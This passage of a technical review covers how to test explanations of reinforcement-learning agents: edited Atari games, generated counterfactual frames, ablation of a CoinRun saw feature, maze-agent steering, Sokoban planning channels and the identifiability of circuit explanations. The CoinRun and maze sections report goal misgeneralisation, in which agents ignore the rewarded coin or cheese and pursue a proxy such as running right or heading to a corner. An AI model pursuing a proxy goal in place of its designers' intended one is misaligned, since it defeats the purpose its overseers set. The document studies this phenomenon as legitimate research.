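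The study also compared the agents with people on one edited version of each of 15 games. Each participant practised one game for 10–15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the edited version for another 15. The 128 people included in the analysis scored higher on the edited version than on the original in 13 games and lower in two. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 games.

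| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
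| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Practice may explain some of the human improvement, because people always played the edited version last and could keep learning during it, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. But practice can hardly explain why most of the agents could no longer cross a road with stationary traffic.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results show that the agents' policies break easily, but the evidence for a *particular* shortcut is much better in Pong than elsewhere. In Pong, they had a specific rival rule and an edit that distinguished it from ball-tracking. In most of the other games, a lower score shows only that the policy depends on something the edit changed. The Boxing agents, for example, may have had a sound strategy but failed to recognise a red player.

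Kangaroo poses a different difficulty, because removing the monkeys also removes a source of reward. The player can earn points by punching monkeys as well as by reaching her joey. PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained directly on this safer version also scored zero. An agent that never learned to look for the joey has failed to learn the game's goal, but its score of zero is only weak evidence of how it chose its actions when monkeys were present.

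### Generating a counterfactual state

Researchers who cannot edit the simulator can train a second network to draw the altered frame. These generated counterfactual states are usually meant to show the smallest change to a state $s$ that would make the agent choose $a'$ instead of $a$, whereas a state edit tests what the agent would do if one chosen thing were different.

The method of Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, separates what matters to the agent's choice from everything else:

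1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. A rival network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make that impossible. The numbers then describe only the parts of the scene that have no bearing on the action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers together with the agent's action probabilities. It has to infer the missing parts of the scene from the probabilities.
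3. A search looks for an internal state of the agent close to the present one in which it would prefer $a'$.
4. The generator receives the old 16 numbers with the *new* action probabilities, and draws the counterfactual frame.

The search in step 3 minimises

$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert_2^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z, a')\big)$$

where $z_0$ is a compressed version of the agent's present internal state, $z$ is the candidate and $\pi(z,a')$ is the probability of $a'$ at that candidate. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely.

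Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactual frames help people find a flawed agent. They trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. After watching a video of each agent, 57% of the thirty participants picked out the flawed one, and none named the flaw. After they studied ten counterfactual frames per agent, 90% picked it out and 60% could name the flaw. The useful clue was that the ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactuals. This may have been clear partly because Olson and colleagues adjusted the method for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see.

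Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each query, an algorithm searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. The share who identified the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, which is within the range of chance. The closest match still often differed in many ways, such as extra aliens or a ship in a new place, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered.

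Generated frames stay closer to the original but may show something impossible. In Seaquest, the player steers a single submarine. When Olson and colleagues used a generator to produce a frame in which the agent would take a different action, it once drew two submarines, although no training frame contained more than one. The extra submarine probably reflects the generator's uncertainty about where to place the only one, rather than any tendency of the agent to respond to a second submarine.

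A more basic check is whether the agent takes the new action when it sees the new frame. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) ran this check on Olson and colleagues' method and found that the method succeeded in only 17–28% of cases. The agents had five or six actions, so choosing at random would succeed 17–20% of the time. The pictures that helped people spot the blind agent were therefore poor evidence about what would change an agent's action. They helped because the generator left the unseen ship unchanged, which it could do even when the new frame didn't produce the new action.

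Huber and colleagues' own method treats the task like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. All frames in which the agent goes left form one group, all frames in which it goes right form another, and a generator $G$ learns to convert frames between groups. Its training combines three goals: the new frame should look real, a classifier should assign it to the target action, and converting it back should recover the original. The last goal has the loss

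$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),\,a) \big\rVert_1$$

which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only frames and the agent's actions, with no access to its network. It produced the intended action in 46–70% of cases. Both sets of figures may be too low, because the agents normally see four consecutive frames and Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of one. Nothing on such a screen appears to move.

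Participants in the user study had to pick out the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, a harder task than identifying a broken agent. One Pac-Man agent had learned from a reward for eating blue ghosts, another from a reward for eating power pills and a third from a reward for staying alive. Participants saw five states per agent and could score one point for each agent.

| What participants saw | Participants | Average score (out of 3) |
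|---|---|---|
| States only | 30 | 0.80 |
| States and Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals | 28 | 1.18 |
| States and Huber and colleagues' counterfactuals | 23 | 1.65 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant. It may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, and the group without any could not lose participants that way. The better understanding also did little to help participants choose an agent to score points or to survive, as the three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of Pac-Man, where an aggressive agent can outscore one that lives longer.

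### Applying the test to policy summaries

The state-editing procedure does not depend on saliency maps. Claims from policy summaries are in some ways easier to test, because they already concern behaviour and a researcher can compare them directly with the agent's actions. But the experiments above mostly took their claims from other sources, and studies of summaries have tended to measure what people conclude rather than whether those conclusions hold when the state is edited.

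Two studies come close to using changed states to test explanations built from selected examples. Frost and colleagues started an agent in a room where it had never started before, which showed that the impression that it would succeed everywhere was false. Huber and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to choose five states per agent, and showed participants this policy summary with altered versions of its scenes. However, the altered scenes served as explanations, and the study did not then test the participants' conclusions in an edited game.

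The need for such tests is more obvious with summaries written by language models, because they state general rules outright. The SySLLM system records 50 games, turns each observation and action into words, and prompts a language model to describe the policy. Admoni and colleagues compared the results with summaries by six experts and found substantial agreement. In a user study, people preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips and identified agents from them at least as well. These comparisons help catch invented details, but experts who watch ordinary play can mistake a coincidence for a rule, and the model's summary can contain the same error.

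Some of the statements are easy to check against records. One summary put the usual length of a game at 15–25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. Testing others requires changing the environment's state. The same agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, and according to its summary it turns towards whichever is nearer. It might instead always look for the key first, and a researcher can't tell these rules apart from ordinary games if the key is usually closer. The researcher could place the door nearby on one side and the key farther away on the other, and see which way the agent turns.

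### When an edit misleads

Even a simple edit can be made in more than one way, and the details can reverse the result. For example, HackAtari has two versions of Freeway with stationary traffic, and in one of them the cars stop at the edge.

| Agent | Original | All cars stopped | All cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

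Someone who tried only the first version would conclude that IMPALA is robust and M-DQN is brittle, but the second version reverses that result. "The agent can cross when the traffic stops" is evidently too coarse a description of what any of the agents learned. Several edits that preserve the same concept test such a claim much better than one edit does.

Whether a test in a state the agent would never reach can count against a claim depends on the claim. Pong's normal opponent never stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. If the agent fails when the opponent is frozen, that cannot refute "this agent beats this opponent", which remains true. The failure does count against "this agent tracks the ball", because that claim implies that the opponent's movements are irrelevant. For a claim about ordinary use, it is safer to choose edited states that the game can produce.

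Past frames also complicate the comparison. Many Atari agents see the last four frames together, so a sudden edit makes the opponent appear to jump, and the agent may react to the jump rather than to the new position. To avoid this, the researcher can redraw the earlier frames to match the edit, or keep the edit in place for a few steps before recording an action.

Atrey and colleagues warn against making repeated edits within one run of a recurrent agent, because the agent carries information forward from the whole game so far and the effect of one edit can persist into the next. Reloading the agent's saved memory before each edit solves that problem, but the memory still comes from a game without the edit. Starting a new game with the edit already in place gives the agent a consistent history, but much else may differ from the original run by the time the agent reaches the scene of interest.

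## Two game-playing agents tested from inside and from outside

Most of the experiments described so far changed either something inside a network or the environment around it. Researchers did both with agents that play two simple video games, CoinRun and a maze game, mostly between 2020 and 2023. Their results show that a well-supported feature label can leave much of an agent's behaviour unexplained.

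### Blinding the CoinRun agent to saws

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a randomly generated level and must get past saws, enemies and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, and any collision with an obstacle ends the level.

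The CoinRun agent with the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature, whose top examples all contained saws, dates from 2020. After about two billion time steps of training, it failed one level in 200. Its network outputs a policy and a *value estimate*, which is roughly the probability that the agent will reach the coin.

The researchers who studied this agent looked for features in the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels at each position on the screen:

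1. They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and recorded the layer's activations.
2. They calculated each activation's *attribution*, meaning how much it contributed to the value estimate.
3. They compressed the attributions into a few directions, each a combination of channels.
4. They labelled each direction by hand from its top-activating examples, shown as patches of screen.

If $a$ stands for the layer's activations and $F(a)$ for the value estimate that the later layers compute from them, the attribution is

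$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(t\,a)\,dt$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The integral averages how sensitive the value estimate is to each activation as all of them grow from zero to their actual size. The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, so they divide the value estimate among the features. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative.

To check the labels, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it could no longer read a chosen direction $v$. In effect, the layer received

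$$a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

instead of $a$, which is a zero ablation built into the network. They made one edit for saws and another for enemies moving left. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels. In a separate test, the original agent played 10,000 levels in which the saws were still deadly but invisible. The table shows the share of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

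| Agent and game | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The saw edit made failures caused by saws more than thirty times as common and hardly affected other failures. The enemy edit serves as a control, because it removed a different direction from the same layer and left saw failures at 0.36%. It was a little less specific than the saw edit, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

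By itself, the figure of 12.76% looks like a complete success. The invisible saws show what complete blindness would have done:

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} = \frac{12.39}{31.83} \approx 0.39$$

Removing the feature had only about 39% of the effect of removing saws from view, so the agent had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the editing procedure raised this figure to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered.

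The 39% is a share of the extra failures, not of the agent's ability to see saws. A level ends at the first collision, so failures rise more slowly than the number of saws the agent misses. If we treat each saw as a small independent risk, the share is about 35%.

Both tests were needed to show this. The invisible saws were needed to measure how often a fully blind agent fails, since it can survive many levels by luck or because no saw is in its way. They also show that the agent relies on seeing saws, but they can't show which features carry that information.

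### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right end earn the same reward. To tell these behaviours apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own agents on a slightly different version of the game, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

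An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the results need a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained another agent in the same way and compared it with a simple program that always moves right and jumps at random.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Trained agent | 59.13% |
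| Agent trained further to seek the coin | 71.70% |

The agent's 59% was less than four percentage points better than the result of a program that cannot see, so it does not by itself show that the agent was looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent gained even this much by avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The agent in the last row had extra training in levels with moved coins. It received no reward there, but a person told it which of two guesses about the goal was right.

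The coin may have slightly influenced the original agents. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin, and their agents missed the coin a little less often than this baseline predicts.

In another change to the game, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to run right or to reach the wall. The agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. "Move right" therefore describes this agent better than "go to the wall".

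More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by another group, found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level could find it anywhere in the level.

### Why the coin's positive attribution did not reveal the failure

These tests used different agents from the 2020 model whose features researchers had inspected. The team that ran the first moved-coin experiments also tested the 2020 model in levels with moved coins and reported, without giving figures, that it ignored the coin too. This model had a feature that responded strongly to coins, and its value estimate rose when a coin appeared, which would naturally suggest that its goal was to get the coin.

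One problem is that the attributions came from frames in which the coin and the end of the level appeared together. Suppose the value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. One network could add one point for the coin and one for the long wall beside it, while another could add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both would give the same estimates in every ordinary level, but their attributions would be very different. The 2020 researchers used this example to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign.

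The top examples had the same limitation. The agent is always at the centre of its screen and the coin was always ahead of it, so coins never appeared in the left half of a frame. No example could show what happened after the agent ran past a coin. The coin feature also responded to a small on-screen indicator that turns white when the agent moves right at full speed.

When Langosco and colleagues applied the same attribution tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally lost its positive attribution. They also compared their own agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

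The other problem is that the value estimate does not choose the actions. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the policy took the agent through it. The value estimate and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even a correct explanation of the value estimate could have led to wrong predictions of what the agent would do.

Removing the coin feature in ordinary levels would probably not have shown whether the agent was seeking the coin or just running right. An agent that runs right would still collect the coin, but so would a coin-seeker that had another way to detect it, and this agent did have another way to detect saws.

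### A maze agent with two tendencies

In the maze game, a mouse searches for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. They also trained versions in which the cheese could appear anywhere in a larger top-right region. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the version with a 5 × 5-square region.

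With the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, this mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues recorded 5,239 runs in mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of runs. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if

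- the cheese was many steps from the decision square;
- the cheese was far from the decision square in a straight line;
- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line.

If the mouse were only seeking the shortest route, straight-line distance would not affect its choice once the number of steps was fixed. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about the second factor than the first because the two are strongly correlated. Still, neither "it seeks the cheese" nor "it goes to the corner" describes the policy well, and this would have been hard to discover from mazes with the cheese in its usual region.

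Mini and colleagues next looked for the source of the cheese-seeking. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze's layout. When they moved the cheese, an area of positive activation moved with it in 11 of these channels. They labelled those 11 by changing the environment, which avoids some of the problems of relying on top-activating examples.

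To test the label, they patched the 11 channels with activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, a patch from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. At decision squares in 200 mazes, these patches changed the most likely action in 11% of cases, while patches from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed it in 40%.

As a control, they also patched 11 randomly chosen channels. The table shows the average change in action probabilities across all squares of 30 mazes.

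| Channels patched | Source with the cheese in the same place | Source with the cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location changed. But 70% of their average effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained when the location was the same. These channels may carry other information too, or combining activations from two mazes may disturb the network. The averages include many squares where the cheese's location hardly matters, so the results at decision squares are probably more relevant.

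### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then tried to control the mouse by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They chose a target square, found the matching position in channel 55 (one of the 11), and held the activation there at 5.5. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured control by the probability of each correct step on the shortest path to the target. For a path of $t$ steps, the score is the geometric mean

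$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the right action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels.

These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step has a probability of 0.647, the mouse will complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time ($0.647^{10}$). At 0.695, it will do so 2.6% of the time. The mouse can still reach the target after a detour, so the success rate may be much higher.

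Control was weakest for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. When the patched activations came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, and Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese. The reasoning is the same as for the invisible saws, but the evidence is weaker because setting one activation per channel is much cruder than the pattern real cheese produces, which could also explain some of the difference in control.

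They also steered the mouse with two directions, each the difference between the layer's activations for two versions of a maze:

| Direction | How they computed it | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Maze with cheese minus the same maze without | None | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Top-right | Maze with a path further into the corner minus the original maze | More likely to go to the top right | No less likely to go there |

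The cheese direction affected the mouse only when subtracted, and the top-right direction only when added, so a researcher who tried only the opposite operation would have concluded that the direction did nothing. Adding the cheese direction may have failed because the mouse could already see the cheese. Adding the top-right direction can attract the mouse to the corner, but nothing here suggests that the mouse needs this direction to go there.

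At the starting square, subtracting the cheese direction is bound to work, because it turns the activations for the maze with cheese into those for the maze without it. The real test is whether the same subtraction works as the mouse moves through the maze. Mini and colleagues checked this by comparing the subtraction with removing the cheese from the maze. In some mazes the mouse behaved identically in both cases, but in others it did not. "The mouse cannot see the cheese" is therefore a good but inexact description of what the subtraction does.

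### Later studies

Later tests from the outside have been much larger. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some on two different goals in succession. They then placed each agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training never required them to choose between these objects.

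The objects' shape usually mattered more than their colour. Colour mattered more in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. When two features are equally good guides in training, which one an agent follows evidently depends on the details of the experiment. Brown and Young did not test what inside the networks produces these preferences.

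Other studies have looked inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel in one agent's memory and labelled 59 as *path channels*. These are active on squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. To test the label, the researchers stopped channels from carrying information from one step to the next, but still let them respond to the current screen.

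| Channels affected | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the larger number of path channels does not alone explain why they matter more. Editing path channels also made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 88.1% of cases. The rate was 53.2% for the channels that represent only the agent's own path, partly because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

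Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the agent's weights and tested it on a larger board. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend its planned paths by 1.4. One level is little evidence of general ability, but they had used their account of the network to choose which weights to change.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an agent on Sokoban levels designed so that it would normally take a short route. Adding directions learned by probes to the agent's activations steered it away from that route far more often than adding random directions did.

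The most direct recent comparison is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, reads a maze as text and chooses one move at a time. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the agent's performance. But when the maze contained a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

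Inside the network, a probe could approximately locate the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues then patched in activations from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that a different move was correct. Patching a single layer did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only when the patch was applied at the words describing the maze or at the last position before the answer. In all 144 control cases, where both mazes had the same correct move, patching left the answer unchanged.

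The success with all layers reveals little about how the model finds its way. Replacing everything the network computes at the words describing the maze is almost the same as giving it a different maze, and replacing everything just before the answer is close to replacing the answer. The changed mazes show what affects this agent's choices, but the patches have not yet shown which internal representations it uses to make them. *STAGE* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with the robot policy OpenVLA, where patching one layer moved the action towards the action for a different target in only 37 of 100 cases.

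## What a passed or failed check establishes

The CoinRun experiments needed both invisible saws and an edit to the network because each test ruled out explanations that the other could not. A made-up example small enough to work through completely shows how different tests rule out different explanations.

### Three policies that play alike

In this version of Pong, heights run from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 100 at the top, and the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball. Three policies choose where to send their own paddle:

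- *Policy A* goes to the height given by its ball feature.
- *Policy B* goes to the height of the opponent's paddle.
- *Policy C* goes to the height given by its ball feature, unless that feature is zero. In that case it goes to the height of the opponent's paddle.

All three networks have the same ball feature. Its value is the ball's height, or zero when no ball is on the screen. In policy B, no later layer uses it.

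During normal play the three policies make identical moves, so their clips look the same. Their ball features also have the same top-activating frames, and a probe could read the ball's height from any of the three. The table shows where each policy sends its paddle when the ball is at height 70.

| Test | Ball feature | Opponent's paddle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
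| Ablate the ball feature | 0 | 70 | **0** | 70 | 70 |
| Patch it from a frame with the ball at 30 | 30 | 70 | **30** | 70 | **30** |
| Steer by clamping it at 90 | 90 | 70 | **90** | 70 | **90** |
| Freeze the opponent at 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 | **40** | 70 |

Freezing the opponent separates B from A and C, and ablation separates A from B and C. Together they separate all three: A misses the ball only after the ablation, B misses it only when the opponent freezes, and C never misses it. (B is the invented version of what most of the real Pong agents seem to have learned.)

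Ablation alone could wrongly suggest that C, like B, doesn't use the ball feature. C uses it in every normal frame but has a backup for when it is missing. Patching distinguishes C from B because it gives C a wrong height instead of a missing one.

The result for C also depends on the replacement value. If the experimenter sets the feature to its average, say 50, C receives what looks like an ordinary ball height, so it never switches to the backup and goes to 50, as A does.

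The full table does not identify C's backup, because a policy whose backup is a second ball detector would match C in every row. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to both ablate the feature and freeze the opponent at 40. C then goes to 40, while the policy with the second detector goes to 70. Patching one site at a time has a similar limitation.

### A fourth policy

Policy D acts on its ball feature exactly as A does but computes it differently. A measures the ball's distance from the bottom wall, while D measures the distance from the top wall and subtracts it from 100. Both get 70, and everything after that step is the same, so D matches A in every row of the table. Repeating the tests on a million frames would not distinguish the two policies, because none of the tests examines the step where they differ.

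A different test would distinguish A from D. If the experimenter lowers the top wall to 90 and leaves the ball at 70, D measures a distance of 20 and sends its paddle to 80, while A still goes to 70. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can't be told apart by looking at them or weighing them but can be with a magnet. They use the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot separate. Given only the five rows of the table, A and D are in the same class.

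Trained policies can be just as hard to tell apart. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. Using a model checker, which computes every state a policy can reach and how likely each one is, they found that 82 networks behaved identically. But when they measured how sensitive each network was to inputs such as fuel and position, the order of importance differed between networks.

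When five of these policies were given a longer task with seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. Their different rankings may not be the reason, because a longer task includes job counts that the networks never saw in training, and the study did not test whether the rankings predicted which policies would fail. The study does show that identical behaviour in one task, even when a program has checked every reachable state, does not guarantee similar behaviour in a slightly different task.

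### How many explanations can fit one network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence is enough to determine it. For the four Pong policies, the tests in the table identify whether a policy acts on its ball feature, but not how it computes that feature.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

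- *Starting from the network.* They found every part of the network, or *circuit*, that gives the right answers by itself, and listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.
- *Starting from an algorithm.* They took two ways of building XOR from logic gates and looked for neurons that matched the gates perfectly under interchange interventions.

The first search found 85 circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The second found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

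As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. In the second search, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ in a single connection. The second search is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms got a perfect score on an interventional test. Larger networks with richer tasks might be more constrained, but Méloux and colleagues argue that this would have to be shown. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

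*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a case that resembles policy C. Two internal units each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose an explanation passes if the units it names still give the right output after the experimenter sets the others to zero. "Unit 1", "unit 2" and "both units" all pass. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both units", the only complete answer, and leaves the other two tied.

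Extra interventions can rule out explanations that passed earlier checks. If the experimenter sets unit 1 to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which "unit 2" alone cannot explain. The same test on unit 2 rules out "unit 1". As long as the measurements are exact, each new test either narrows the set of surviving explanations or leaves it unchanged. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the surviving explanations.

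One rival explanation is always that the network has learned nothing relevant and the method would have found a pattern anyway. To test this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 copies that have random weights. Probes on the trained model told positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. The same comparison works for ablation or patching scores. If the trained network beats all $B$ random ones, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random copies are enough to get below 0.05.

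### Unstated assumptions

Any conclusion from a causal intervention depends on assumptions about the explanations that the test did not rule out. For example, a patching result supports a claim about the normal computation only if the patch did not work through a pathway that is normally unused. *Position* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) argues that every paper that makes a causal claim should list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

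In an audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score, such as a large ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. Three more drew the same inference but included some caveats.

A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but it adds little evidence because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which cannot show what sections a paper contains. The coders agreed on how well assumptions were disclosed in only 57% of the papers. The ten-paper audit has weaknesses too, since one person coded papers that Lin and Liu had chosen for the purpose. It also describes Huang and colleagues' audit of neuron labels as ablating single neurons, when that audit patched groups of them.

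Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read to mean more than the evidence supports. For instance, a paper might call a set of components "*the* circuit" for a behaviour after showing only that patching them changes the behaviour.

### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets people predict and control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defended their patching method partly on pragmatic grounds.

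Joshi and colleagues reply that success in one setting is a reason to expect success in another only if the evidence rules out explanations that would fail there. They cite edits to language models that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

The Pong policies suggest that both sides are right, but about different uses. Someone who plans to use an agent on a smaller court needs to distinguish A from D, while someone who wants to know how it will play against new opponents does not. The pragmatic view is therefore sound as long as the researcher names the use and tests the differences that matter for it. Researchers still can't assume that an explanation will hold for uses they didn't consider.

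### What an average covers

Each row of the Pong table describes one frame. Real experiments average over many inputs and often over many interventions, and the result is a fact about that particular mixture. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper from July, makes this explicit by writing the quantity behind such a claim as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\ I \sim \Pi}\,\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

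where $X$ is an input from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from the distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. Changing either distribution changes the claim.

In one of Asiaee's experiments, the explanation was a smaller version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer kept. Each test replaced some of these neurons' values with values from another image, in both versions of the network, and checked whether the two versions still predicted the same digit. They agreed 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of replacement, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The claim that the smaller network behaves like the original under interventions is therefore well supported at the 10% replacement rate but poorly supported at 50%.

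An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Suppose steering raises the paddle by 10 in 70 of 100 frames and lowers it by 10 in the other 30. The average is a rise of 4, the same as for an agent whose paddle rises by 4 in every frame.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, reports two such problems in real models. In one, an SAE feature appeared to matter for the IOI task as a whole, but its activations showed it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. In the other, a language model's average answer to questions about gun rights changed smoothly as the steering strength increased, but for a significant fraction of the questions, steering pushed the answer the wrong way.

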